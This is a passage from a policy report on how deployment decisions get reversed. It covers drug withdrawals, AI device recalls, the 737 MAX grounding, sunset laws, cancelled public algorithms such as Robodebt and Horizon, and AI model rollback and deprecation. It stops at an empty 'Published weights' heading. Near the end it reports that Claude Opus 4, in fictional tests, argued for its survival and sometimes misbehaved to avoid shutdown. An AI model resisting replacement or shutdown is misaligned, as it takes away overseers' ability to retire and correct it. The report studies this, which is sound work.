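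The law also sets out the steps of a contested withdrawal. As Troutman Pepper (2024) describes them, the FDA sends the company a proposal with its reasons and offers a meeting. The company can appeal in writing, and the public can comment. The FDA then publishes its response to the comments and, if the company asks, convenes an advisory committee.

Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, was the first to go through this procedure. Kaltenboeck and colleagues put the time from proposal to withdrawal at seven months, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin, a breast cancer treatment whose maker also fought the FDA. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024* says the agency's own council on accelerated approval judged the new process an improvement, mainly because it used less staff time. But one easy case is weak evidence of how later ones will go. Pepaxto's maker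 had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so it had no American sales to protect by delaying.

FDORA also lets the FDA accept a failed trial as good enough. The trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, missed its main goal. Treated patients gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, and those on placebo gained 1.9. The FDA still gave the drug full approval for patients who could walk, partly because families valued improvements on other measures. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly told the company to stop shipping the drug. Parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who can walk. Officials don't have to act on the result of a test agreed in advance, though they do have to explain why they departed from it.

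Good records also matter for drug approvals. In 2025 the HHS inspector general reviewed 24 of the FDA's accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, says that records of some meetings with the company seemed to be missing from the file for one of the three.

### A European approval that expires every year

The European Union's equivalent, the conditional marketing authorisation, lasts for one year. The company must apply for renewal six months before it expires and report on the studies it still has to complete. In principle, this gives regulators a chance every year to let a drug's authorisation expire instead of having to revoke it.

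Regulators have seldom revoked conditional authorisations for medicines. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the scheme, from 2006 to 2016, and counted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard authorisations, companies had given up two for commercial reasons, and regulators had revoked none.

Translarna, which treats the same disease as Elevidys, received a conditional EU authorisation in 2014, subject to yearly renewal. A trial missed its main goal the following year, but regulators renewed the authorisation on condition that the company ran another. That trial also had disappointing results, and in September 2023 the agency's scientific committee advised against renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission sent the matter back to the committee, and the authorisation ended only in March 2025. Under EU rules a drug stays authorised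 while a timely renewal application is pending, so the yearly expiry date did not shorten the dispute.

Ocaliva, a liver drug, was on sale in both the European Union and the United States when its trial failed. The European Commission revoked its authorisation in 2024, but a court challenge delayed the effect by about three months. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on the market, and its maker withdrew it in 2025 after the FDA had found further safety problems. European regulators were faster here, but they acted through a special review, so the annual expiry of the drug's authorisation does not explain their speed.

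### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison, because regulators have already authorised hundreds that contain AI. Most reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company usually does not have to test the device on patients first.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

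About 43 per cent of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Several recalls can concern the same device, however, and 96.6 per cent of the devices had no recall in their first year. In the United States, device recalls include corrections as well as removals, so a company may "recall" software by sending hospitals a patch.

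The devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers allowed for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring trials on patients before clearance, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data, similar to accelerated approval for medicines.

The link is plausible, but recall counts are an imperfect measure of quality because a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices and had 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers wonder whether investors push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to handle the reports. The study could not count faults that companies fixed in ordinary software updates. Healthcare Brew (2025)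 reports that the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the figures.

### Approving changes in advance

A company that improves an AI device may have to ask the FDA for clearance again. FDORA created a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, and it has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the company intends to make.
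2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results a new version must achieve before release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still detects at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs in a test set. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it must go back to the FDA.

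The plan needs a fixed standard. If it only required each version to come within one percentage point of the previous one, a device that began at 95 per cent could fall to 90 after five updates, all of which passed. To prevent a related problem, FDORA requires another company claiming that its device is equivalent to this one to compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker updated later under the plan.

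These plans spare regulators from reviewing every small change, and patients get improvements sooner. But they cover only how a device may change, so a hospital could install ten approved updates without anyone asking whether it still needs the device.

### Grounding an aircraft and letting it back

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reopened the matter and in November ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

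China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA wanted proof that the crashes were connected before acting, so it waited until 13 March, when new evidence suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. The others considered two similar crashes of a new model within five months reason enough. Both approaches are defensible when a fault is rare and ambiguous, but by then the FAA also had its own forecast of more crashes.

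The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. In November 2020 the FAA published the conditions for return. For every aircraft, the airline had to:

- install new flight-control software, which compares two sensors where the old version relied on one, and which can push the nose down only once each time it triggers;
- update the cockpit displays, so that pilots see a warning if the sensors disagree;
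- move some of the wiring to the tail;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator. Authorities outside the United States made their own decisions. The European Union cleared the aircraft in January 2021 with some requirements of its own, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

This grounding is a good model of suspension because an inspector could check each condition on each aircraft. It had no end date, so Boeing could not get its aircraft back into service by waiting. Boeing put the direct cost at about $20 billion, and every extra month added to it. A drug company with an overdue confirmatory trial, by contrast, gains money from delay. Whoever designs a review of an AI system could check whether the supplier would gain or lose money while the review continues.

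Suspensions can also be short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines were flying some of the aircraft again within a week. The suspension was short because it was clear which part had failed and how to check it. Few faults in AI systems are that easy to locate, so operators should expect most suspensions to be long.

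### Laws that end unless someone renews them

Texas has used sunset review for its state agencies since 1977. The law creating an agency usually gives it an end date about 12 years away. As that date approaches, the agency evaluates itself, and the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission investigate whether the state still needs it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds hearings and makes recommendations. If the legislature does not then pass a law to continue the agency, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs.

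The commission counts about 40 agencies abolished and roughly 50 more merged into others or stripped of their functions. Some were minor, such as the Pink Bollworm Commission, which dealt with a cotton pest. The legislature continues most of the agencies that come up for review, often after changing how they work. The count doesn't show whether the agencies that continued deserved to, or how many of the others the state would have abolished anyway.

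An expiry date puts little pressure on an agency that people can't do without. In 2017 a political dispute held up the bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, and the governor called a special session at which legislators extended the board. The deadline gave one side leverage in a dispute over other laws but did not prompt legislators to reassess the board.

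The record is similar elsewhere. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that 36 American states had adopted sunset laws and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Sunset reviews took a lot of legislators' time and ended few agencies. At the federal level, 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent and extended the other two.

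Sunset review is useful even when it ends nothing, because agencies have to explain themselves and reformers get a bill to which they can attach changes. But these records give little reason to hope that expiry dates will remove bad AI systems. Renewal is the usual result, and it is most likely for whatever people depend on most.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

These systems of review depend on somebody collecting evidence that could count against the product. A drug company runs its own confirmatory trial and has an obvious interest in the result, but the FDA agrees to the design beforehand and outsiders can see whether the trial failed. A supplier of AI software may never learn what happened to the people its system scored, because its customers hold those records. An agency that builds its own system usually also chooses the measure of success. DWP, for example, scores its fraud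 model by counting every refusal as a success, whether or not the refusal was correct.

Operators could borrow more from drug trials. Once an agency applies a model to everybody, it has no comparison group. The advisers on Makena feared a similar problem, that women would avoid a trial of a drug they could buy. An agency can keep a comparison group by introducing the model in some offices before others, or by continuing to choose a small share of cases at random. It has to arrange this before the full launch, for the same reason that FDORA lets the FDA insist on an early trial.

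Time limits from medicine transfer less well to AI. The Makena on sale in 2022 was the same substance that the FDA had approved in 2011, so the trial result applied to it. A supplier may replace an AI model several times in the three and a half years that the FDA typically allows for a confirmatory trial. It can then answer a bad result by saying that the tested version no longer exists, and sometimes the new version will be better. Reviewers of AI need quicker tests that they can repeat on each version. The 737 MAX is a better precedent because regulators tested the changed software before they let the aircraft carry passengers again.

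The lack of a substitute is a weaker reason to keep a product in use than it seems. The FDA withdrew Makena even though no other drug was approved for the same purpose. One of the advisers, Dr Ellenberg, said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The same reasoning applies to an AI model that adds nothing to the judgement of the staff who use it, because they can carry on without it. It does not apply to a system that has taken over a whole task. Airlines could fly older aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, though they cancelled many flights. A hospital with an AI system running its appointments, and nobody left who can do it by hand, is closer to the position of Texas with its medical board, and may have to renew the system even if it is badly flawed.

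## Public-sector systems that were cancelled or defended

Agencies sometimes give up automated systems they have come to depend on. Since 2022, researchers have published three collections of such cases, which explain much about how cancellations happen. The collections are less useful for judging how often agencies cancel the systems they should, so a few bad systems that lasted for years also deserve a close look.

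### Who gets a system cancelled

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and campaign groups for examples, and searched news reports and official documents. Of the 61 systems they found, 32 concerned policing or the courts and 12 concerned benefits.

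That total overstates how many working systems governments switched off. Eighteen entries are pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition in places where the police may never have used it. Three systems never got beyond development, and nine ended after a pilot. Only 31 had gone into use before an agency stopped them.

The table shows the main factors behind the 61 decisions. A case can count in several rows.

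| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists published critical investigations | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review criticised it | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

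The row for legal action combines nine bans passed by city councils with ten challenges to particular systems. Eight of those challenges succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the remaining case the agency stopped using the system before a court could review it.

Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason for cancellation, but agencies that cite them may be repeating what a newspaper or a court has just shown. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended after an official review or a legal challenge. These counts don't establish who noticed the problems first.

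Contracts can also keep a bad system going. When Indiana automated its benefits administration, thousands of people wrongly lost food stamps, health cover and other support. The supplier still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two sides fought a long and expensive court battle.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in business and government. The researchers searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and chose cases from different fields with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. The 24 is a generous count, because it includes any product that at least one customer had dropped. Dozens of American police departments used the crime-prediction software PredPol, for example, and some kept it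 after others had cancelled their contracts.

In a typical campaign, somebody discovered that an algorithm existed or was doing harm, critics gathered and publicised evidence, and the owner argued with them before deciding what to do. Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice, though few explained why. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop using the tool. Courts took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement.

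Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems organisations use on other people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. A chatbot was also easier to drop than an algorithm built into an agency's routine. When a court ruled against the algorithm Arkansas used to allocate care, officials had to scramble to train human assessors because they had not prepared a fallback.

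The reasons for cancellation look different in a later study of public and private systems, *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026). The study reviewed 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of these cases. But people who work on AI, surveyed for the same study, described 12 abandoned projects, most of which had never reached users, and mainly blamed technical problems, lack of resources and changes within the organisation.

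Both results are believable, because an incident database collects scandals and a survey of developers also finds projects that failed without publicity. Organisations may also leave out some of their reasons in public. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, complained that it produced misinformation, but when the university took it offline, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

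### The systems missing from the lists

A list of cancellations leaves out every system that should have ended but did not. It therefore cannot show how often bad systems survive, and it can mislead people about what gets a system cancelled.

Suppose agencies cancel 40 systems in a year, newspapers had covered ten of them, and the coverage made no difference. A researcher who searches newspapers will find those ten, and perhaps five of the other 30 through personal contacts. Press coverage will appear in two thirds of the researcher's cases, although the true share is a quarter. Even the true share would not show whether coverage leads agencies to cancel systems. To find that out, the researcher would also need to compare the survival rate of systems that got bad press with that of systems journalists ignored.

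Johnson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including 16 algorithms that were still in use, but they chose only algorithms that somebody had campaigned against. Their sample therefore leaves out systems that make poor decisions but draw no opposition because the people affected have never heard of them.

Chappidi and Singh also asked their respondents about projects that had continued against their better judgement, and heard of five. In one, a client went ahead with an AI product to extract details from leases after a warning that it might make things up. The five cases are useful examples, but the survey had only 28 respondents, and nobody asked the managers who had overruled them. Their other figure, 91 abandonments among 2,109 entries (about 4 per cent), doesn't measure how often organisations remove bad systems, because many of the incidents didn't justify removing anything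 and reporters may have missed some removals.

A cancellation does not prove that a system was bad. Boston's school officials used an algorithm to plan bus routes, hoping to make pick-up times fairer between communities. According to Redden and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union called the effort admirable, but officials had not consulted parents, and they dropped the new timetable after protests. The algorithm may have been doing roughly what the officials wanted.

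Histories of long-running failures can fill part of this gap, because these systems were for years among those that stayed in use. None of the three below involves modern machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme did simple arithmetic, Britain's Horizon is accounting software, and the American kidney-function formula can be calculated on a pocket calculator. They still matter for AI because the main obstacles to reopening each decision were legal and organisational. They also lasted for years even though their workings were much easier to check than a neural network's would be.

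### Robodebt

From 2016 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits it said it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If someone didn't explain a difference, the government could treat the average as their real income and demand repayment.

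The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she reported nothing. She owes nothing, but she has to find old payslips to prove it. Before the scheme, staff generally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for the records.

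The first warning came in December 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The 2015 proposal to the Cabinet promised large savings and stated that the scheme required no new legislation.

Many people complained soon after the launch, and some who had received false demands organised a campaign called Not My Debt. In an April 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, called for clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not rule on whether the scheme was lawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office on that question.

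Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had meanwhile begun to rule that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. An appeal could have produced a judgment covering the whole scheme. Each tribunal ruling dealt with one person and stayed unpublished, so, as with DWP's fraud model, someone could win their case without anybody having to reconsider the system.

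Legal aid lawyers in Victoria forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful by taking individual cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the government recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In the second, the government asked its Solicitor-General for an opinion, and he advised that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts in this way and conceded the case.

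By then nearly five years had passed since the first legal warning, and the scheme had been running for more than three of those years. Redden and colleagues report that people lost their homes and fell ill while debt collectors pursued them for money they did not owe. The researchers also found a similar case in Michigan, where the state used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015, despite known problems with its accuracy. Michigan's legislature later required staff to make fraud findings by hand.

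In 2021 an Australian judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in a class action settlement. The royal commission's 2023 report revealed much more about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

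### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system in Britain's post offices. The state-owned Post Office began installing it nationally in 1999, and Fujitsu runs it. Self-employed subpostmasters operate most branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

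Staff had noticed unexplained differences in branch accounts during trials, before the national rollout was complete. In 2004, an independent expert reviewing the evidence in a dispute between the Post Office and subpostmistress Julie Wolstenholme concluded that the system in her branch was defective. The Post Office settled her case and kept prosecuting other people.

The law made it hard for defendants to blame the software. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Lawyers criticised this rule as a needless burden, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. Fujitsu kept the logs of known errors, while a subpostmaster could see little beyond the figures on the branch terminal, so in practice the defendant needed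 evidence that the other side held. The burden was just as heavy in the civil courts. Lee Castleton represented himself when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay costs of £321,000.

Every conviction gave the Post Office another reason not to check Horizon. In 2010 an internal review defended the system and discussed whether to commission an independent one. It warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and would have to halt its prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system. This partly resembles escalation of commitment, but the Post Office risked more than embarrassment, because if Horizon was unreliable, the Post Office had helped send innocent people to prison.

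The Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012 under pressure from members of Parliament. The firm's first report described two faults that had affected 76 branches. A barrister then warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to tell courts about known bugs. Prosecutions mostly stopped, but the Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and didn't disclose the barrister's advice until 2020.

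The subpostmasters reopened the matter themselves when a group of 555 sued the Post Office. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The ruling came 20 years after the rollout began and 15 years after the expert's findings in the Wolstenholme case.

Compensating victims and overturning convictions took even longer. The Post Office settled the group's claim for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, but more than 900 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon evidence, and many never appealed. After a television drama caused public outrage in January 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring individual appeals. The government did not begin consulting on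 changing the presumption about computers until January 2025. By June 2025, victims had received more than £1 billion.

The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025. It had abandoned an earlier plan to move to an IBM system, and its later attempt to build a replacement ran far behind schedule and over budget. It therefore extended Fujitsu's contract to 2024, then to 2025, and then to 2026. Some extension was reasonable, since branches need an accounting system and the High Court judge had found the latest version much more reliable than the earlier ones. But the Post Office could at any time have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft while continuing to run the system.

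### The race coefficient in a kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that some formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The developers of these formulas had found that Black participants in their studies had better kidney function, on average, than creatinine alone suggested.

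A formula that many laboratories used from 2009 multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. This mattered for transplants because an American patient who isn't on dialysis can start to build up waiting time only when eGFR falls to 20. If the formula gave 18 for a white patient, it gave an otherwise identical Black patient:

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

The white patient could start waiting at once, while the Black patient had to get sicker first. Because people who have waited longer get priority, the delay could also mean a later transplant.

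Medical students and doctors objected that race is a crude stand-in for biology, and a Boston hospital stopped using the race coefficient in its kidney-function formula in 2017. Defenders replied that the coefficient made estimates more accurate on average, and that removing it could lead doctors to underdose some Black patients. Both arguments had merit. The race-free formula published in 2021 somewhat underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others.

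The professional societies reopened the question without waiting for a court. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* records that the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which recommended a race-neutral formula. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, then barred race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. That was five years after the Boston hospital's decision and 13 years after the 2009 formula was introduced.

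The ban helped new patients but left those already on the list with the wrong starting dates. OPTN approved a correction in December 2022 that took effect the following month. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), every transplant programme had to review its waiting list, apply for corrections for affected Black patients, and certify by 3 January 2024 that it had done so. It also had to notify everyone on its list before and after the review. Patients therefore did not have to discover the error and complain, as people affected by Robodebt did. One woman told Good Morning America that her starting date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

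A March 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues measured the results. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 patients received waiting-time corrections between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The corrections totalled 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years per patient. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that the change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study compared transplant rates before and after the change and wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the increase.

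Many people received no correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of the 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre received one. Another 104 did not because the centre lacked the laboratory results it needed. Twenty-six had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list, and nine had died. The correction also could not help people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant because their eGFR looked too high. And because there are too few kidneys, restoring the waiting time one patient lost to the formula moves somebody else down the list.

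Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after deployment did not revisit the decisions it had already made. When governments do pay compensation, it may arrive slowly. The Dutch tax authority accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) cites official reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims had been paid.

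### What kept the decisions closed

The table compares the three histories on the four conditions that keep a deployment decision open.

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Kidney formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Officials had legal advice against the scheme, but outsiders did not | Fujitsu logged errors that defendants could not see | The formula was public, but many patients' old test results were missing |
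| Trigger | None planned; court cases in 2019 | None planned; a group claim that reached judgment in 2019 | None planned; a professional task force in 2020 |
| Authority | The department could stop the scheme but defended it; the tribunal could cancel only single debts | The Post Office ran the system, investigated shortfalls and prosecuted people | OPTN could bind every transplant programme |
| Alternative | Check actual payslips, at a higher cost in staff time | No replacement system was ready, but the Post Office could have stopped relying on the figures as proof | A race-free formula using the same blood test |

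None of the three organisations had set a date or an error rate in advance that would force it to reconsider. They reconsidered only after outsiders or professional bodies had built up enough pressure, which took two decades in the Horizon case.

The Australian and British records would have been damning if the Ombudsman, the courts and the defendants had seen them. In both cases, the organisation that held the evidence also ran the system and had the most to lose from a review. Better documentation would have achieved little unless those outside the organisation could obtain it. Both systems also put the burden of proof on the people who challenged them, unlike the FDA's rules for drugs.

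The kidney formula was easier to change because the alternative cost very little and OPTN had neither designed the formula nor earned money from it. But a cheap alternative is not enough. Some hospitals had managed without the coefficient for years before the national rule changed, and Australian officials routinely checked payslips before Robodebt.

Even one case history can be good evidence that a mechanism exists. The Post Office's 2010 review shows that an organisation can avoid an investigation because of what it might have to disclose. Case histories also show the order of events, which is missing from Redden and colleagues' counts. But three cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. Robodebt and Horizon are well documented because they ended in scandals large enough to prompt public inquiries with the power to demand papers. Many other agencies may have corrected a bad system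 at the first warning, and others may still be running one that nobody has investigated.

To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to start from all deployed systems instead of only the cancelled ones. They can do this for cancer drugs with accelerated approval because the FDA keeps a record of every approval, including those still in force. Few governments have a comparable list of automated systems. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers, which would let researchers pick a group of systems at launch and follow them all. A register would have to keep its entries after a system is switched off and record the date and the reason.

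## What can be undone technically, and what remains

A register could show when an agency switched a system off, but not how much that undid. A company that runs a model on its own computers can often restore last month's version within hours, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. Either way, any letters the system has sent and edits it has made to records remain after it is switched off.

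### Models on the developer's own computers

Many organisations use a large language model by sending requests over the internet to the company that made it. They never hold the weights, so the developer controls which version answers. Customers can usually "pin" a version by requesting it by its exact name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. A floating name refers to whichever version the developer currently prefers. Microsoft lets its cloud customers choose between moving to each new default version, moving when the old version expires, and never moving automatically. With the last option, an application stops working when its model is retired.

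*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning and a fixed set of test prompts to detect changes in the model's behaviour. But pinning may not prevent every change. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper's suspected cause is an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but a model's answers also vary by chance, and one failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

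In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for trouble before extending it to everyone. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and the developer sends 1 per cent of them to the new version. If that version gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, the developer can expect about ten cases on the first day. If it does so once in 100,000, there will probably be none on the first day, but the full release will produce about ten a day. Staged release therefore catches common faults well but often misses faults that are rare or take months to do harm.

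If a new version proves faulty, the developer can roll back by returning users to the earlier one, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. This is quick only while the earlier version is still running somewhere. The cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), so developers retire old ones. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for most models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster.

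The provider therefore sets the date after which an operator can no longer roll back. An operator who moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026 and found a serious fault in December could not switch back through Anthropic's own service, which stopped running Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

Many operators don't act until after a model's shutdown date. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown. The share was 89 per cent for Anthropic's models and 13 per cent for an OpenAI service that was shut down with a full year's notice. Customers of that service had to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may also have led them to plan ahead.

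Late changes didn't always mean that something had broken. Human checkers classed only 40 per cent of the genuine late changes as repairs, and some of the applications were not in active use. The search also missed applications whose owners never fixed them. Some failures were hard to notice, such as when an application for identifying dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

Storing an old model is much cheaper than running it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of later models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This lets Anthropic bring a model back but does not oblige it to. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026, and that developers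 can request access, but it does not promise the same for other models. Storing weights is also risky, because somebody could steal them or put a dangerous model back into service. A regulator that wants to be certain a model won't be used again may prefer deletion, as in the Rite Aid settlement.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for retiring models carefully. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid shutdown. The evidence so far comes from artificial tests, but it suggests that operators should not make a system's removal depend on its cooperation.

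### Why going back can break things

Suppose a company moves its customer-service software to a new model and spends three months adjusting its prompts, its tests and the code that reads the answers. If it then finds a fault and returns to the old model, that model receives prompts written for the new one. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a "behavioural specification", which a different model may interpret differently. The rollback changes the model behind every prompt, and one customer's question may pass through separate prompts for checking safety, identifying what the customer wants, rewriting the search, drafting an answer and formatting it.

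The company can avoid much of this by keeping the old prompts, tests and code alongside the old model and restoring them as a set. It will still lose whatever the new model did better. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how three successive OpenAI models differed on 900 test questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. The table takes their results for the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and reads them in reverse, as a rollback:

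| Test | Change in average score on upgrading | Questions a rollback would improve | Questions a rollback would worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Following instructions | −3.9 points | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Even where the upgrade lowered the average score, reversing it would make some answers worse. The drop in instruction-following scores came almost entirely from formatting, since it shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored surface formatting. A human reader might not mind an extra line of explanation, but it could break a program that expects bare data.

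Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of judgements that had been correct, while going back lost 21.8 per cent. They present this as a warning against returning to older models to save money. However, much of the gap arises because the newer model agreed with human graders on 13 to 17 percentage points more of the passages, so going back was bound to lose more correct judgements than upgrading.

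Their results for two different prompts are more useful to someone considering a rollback. With the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent with the first prompt, but rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent with the second. Rolling back would therefore have improved agreement for a user of the first prompt and reduced it for a user of the second. Neither study rewrote its prompts for the newer model, so they don't measure how much worse an old model performs with prompts written for its successor, but the contrast between the two prompts suggests that the loss could be large.

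### Published weights

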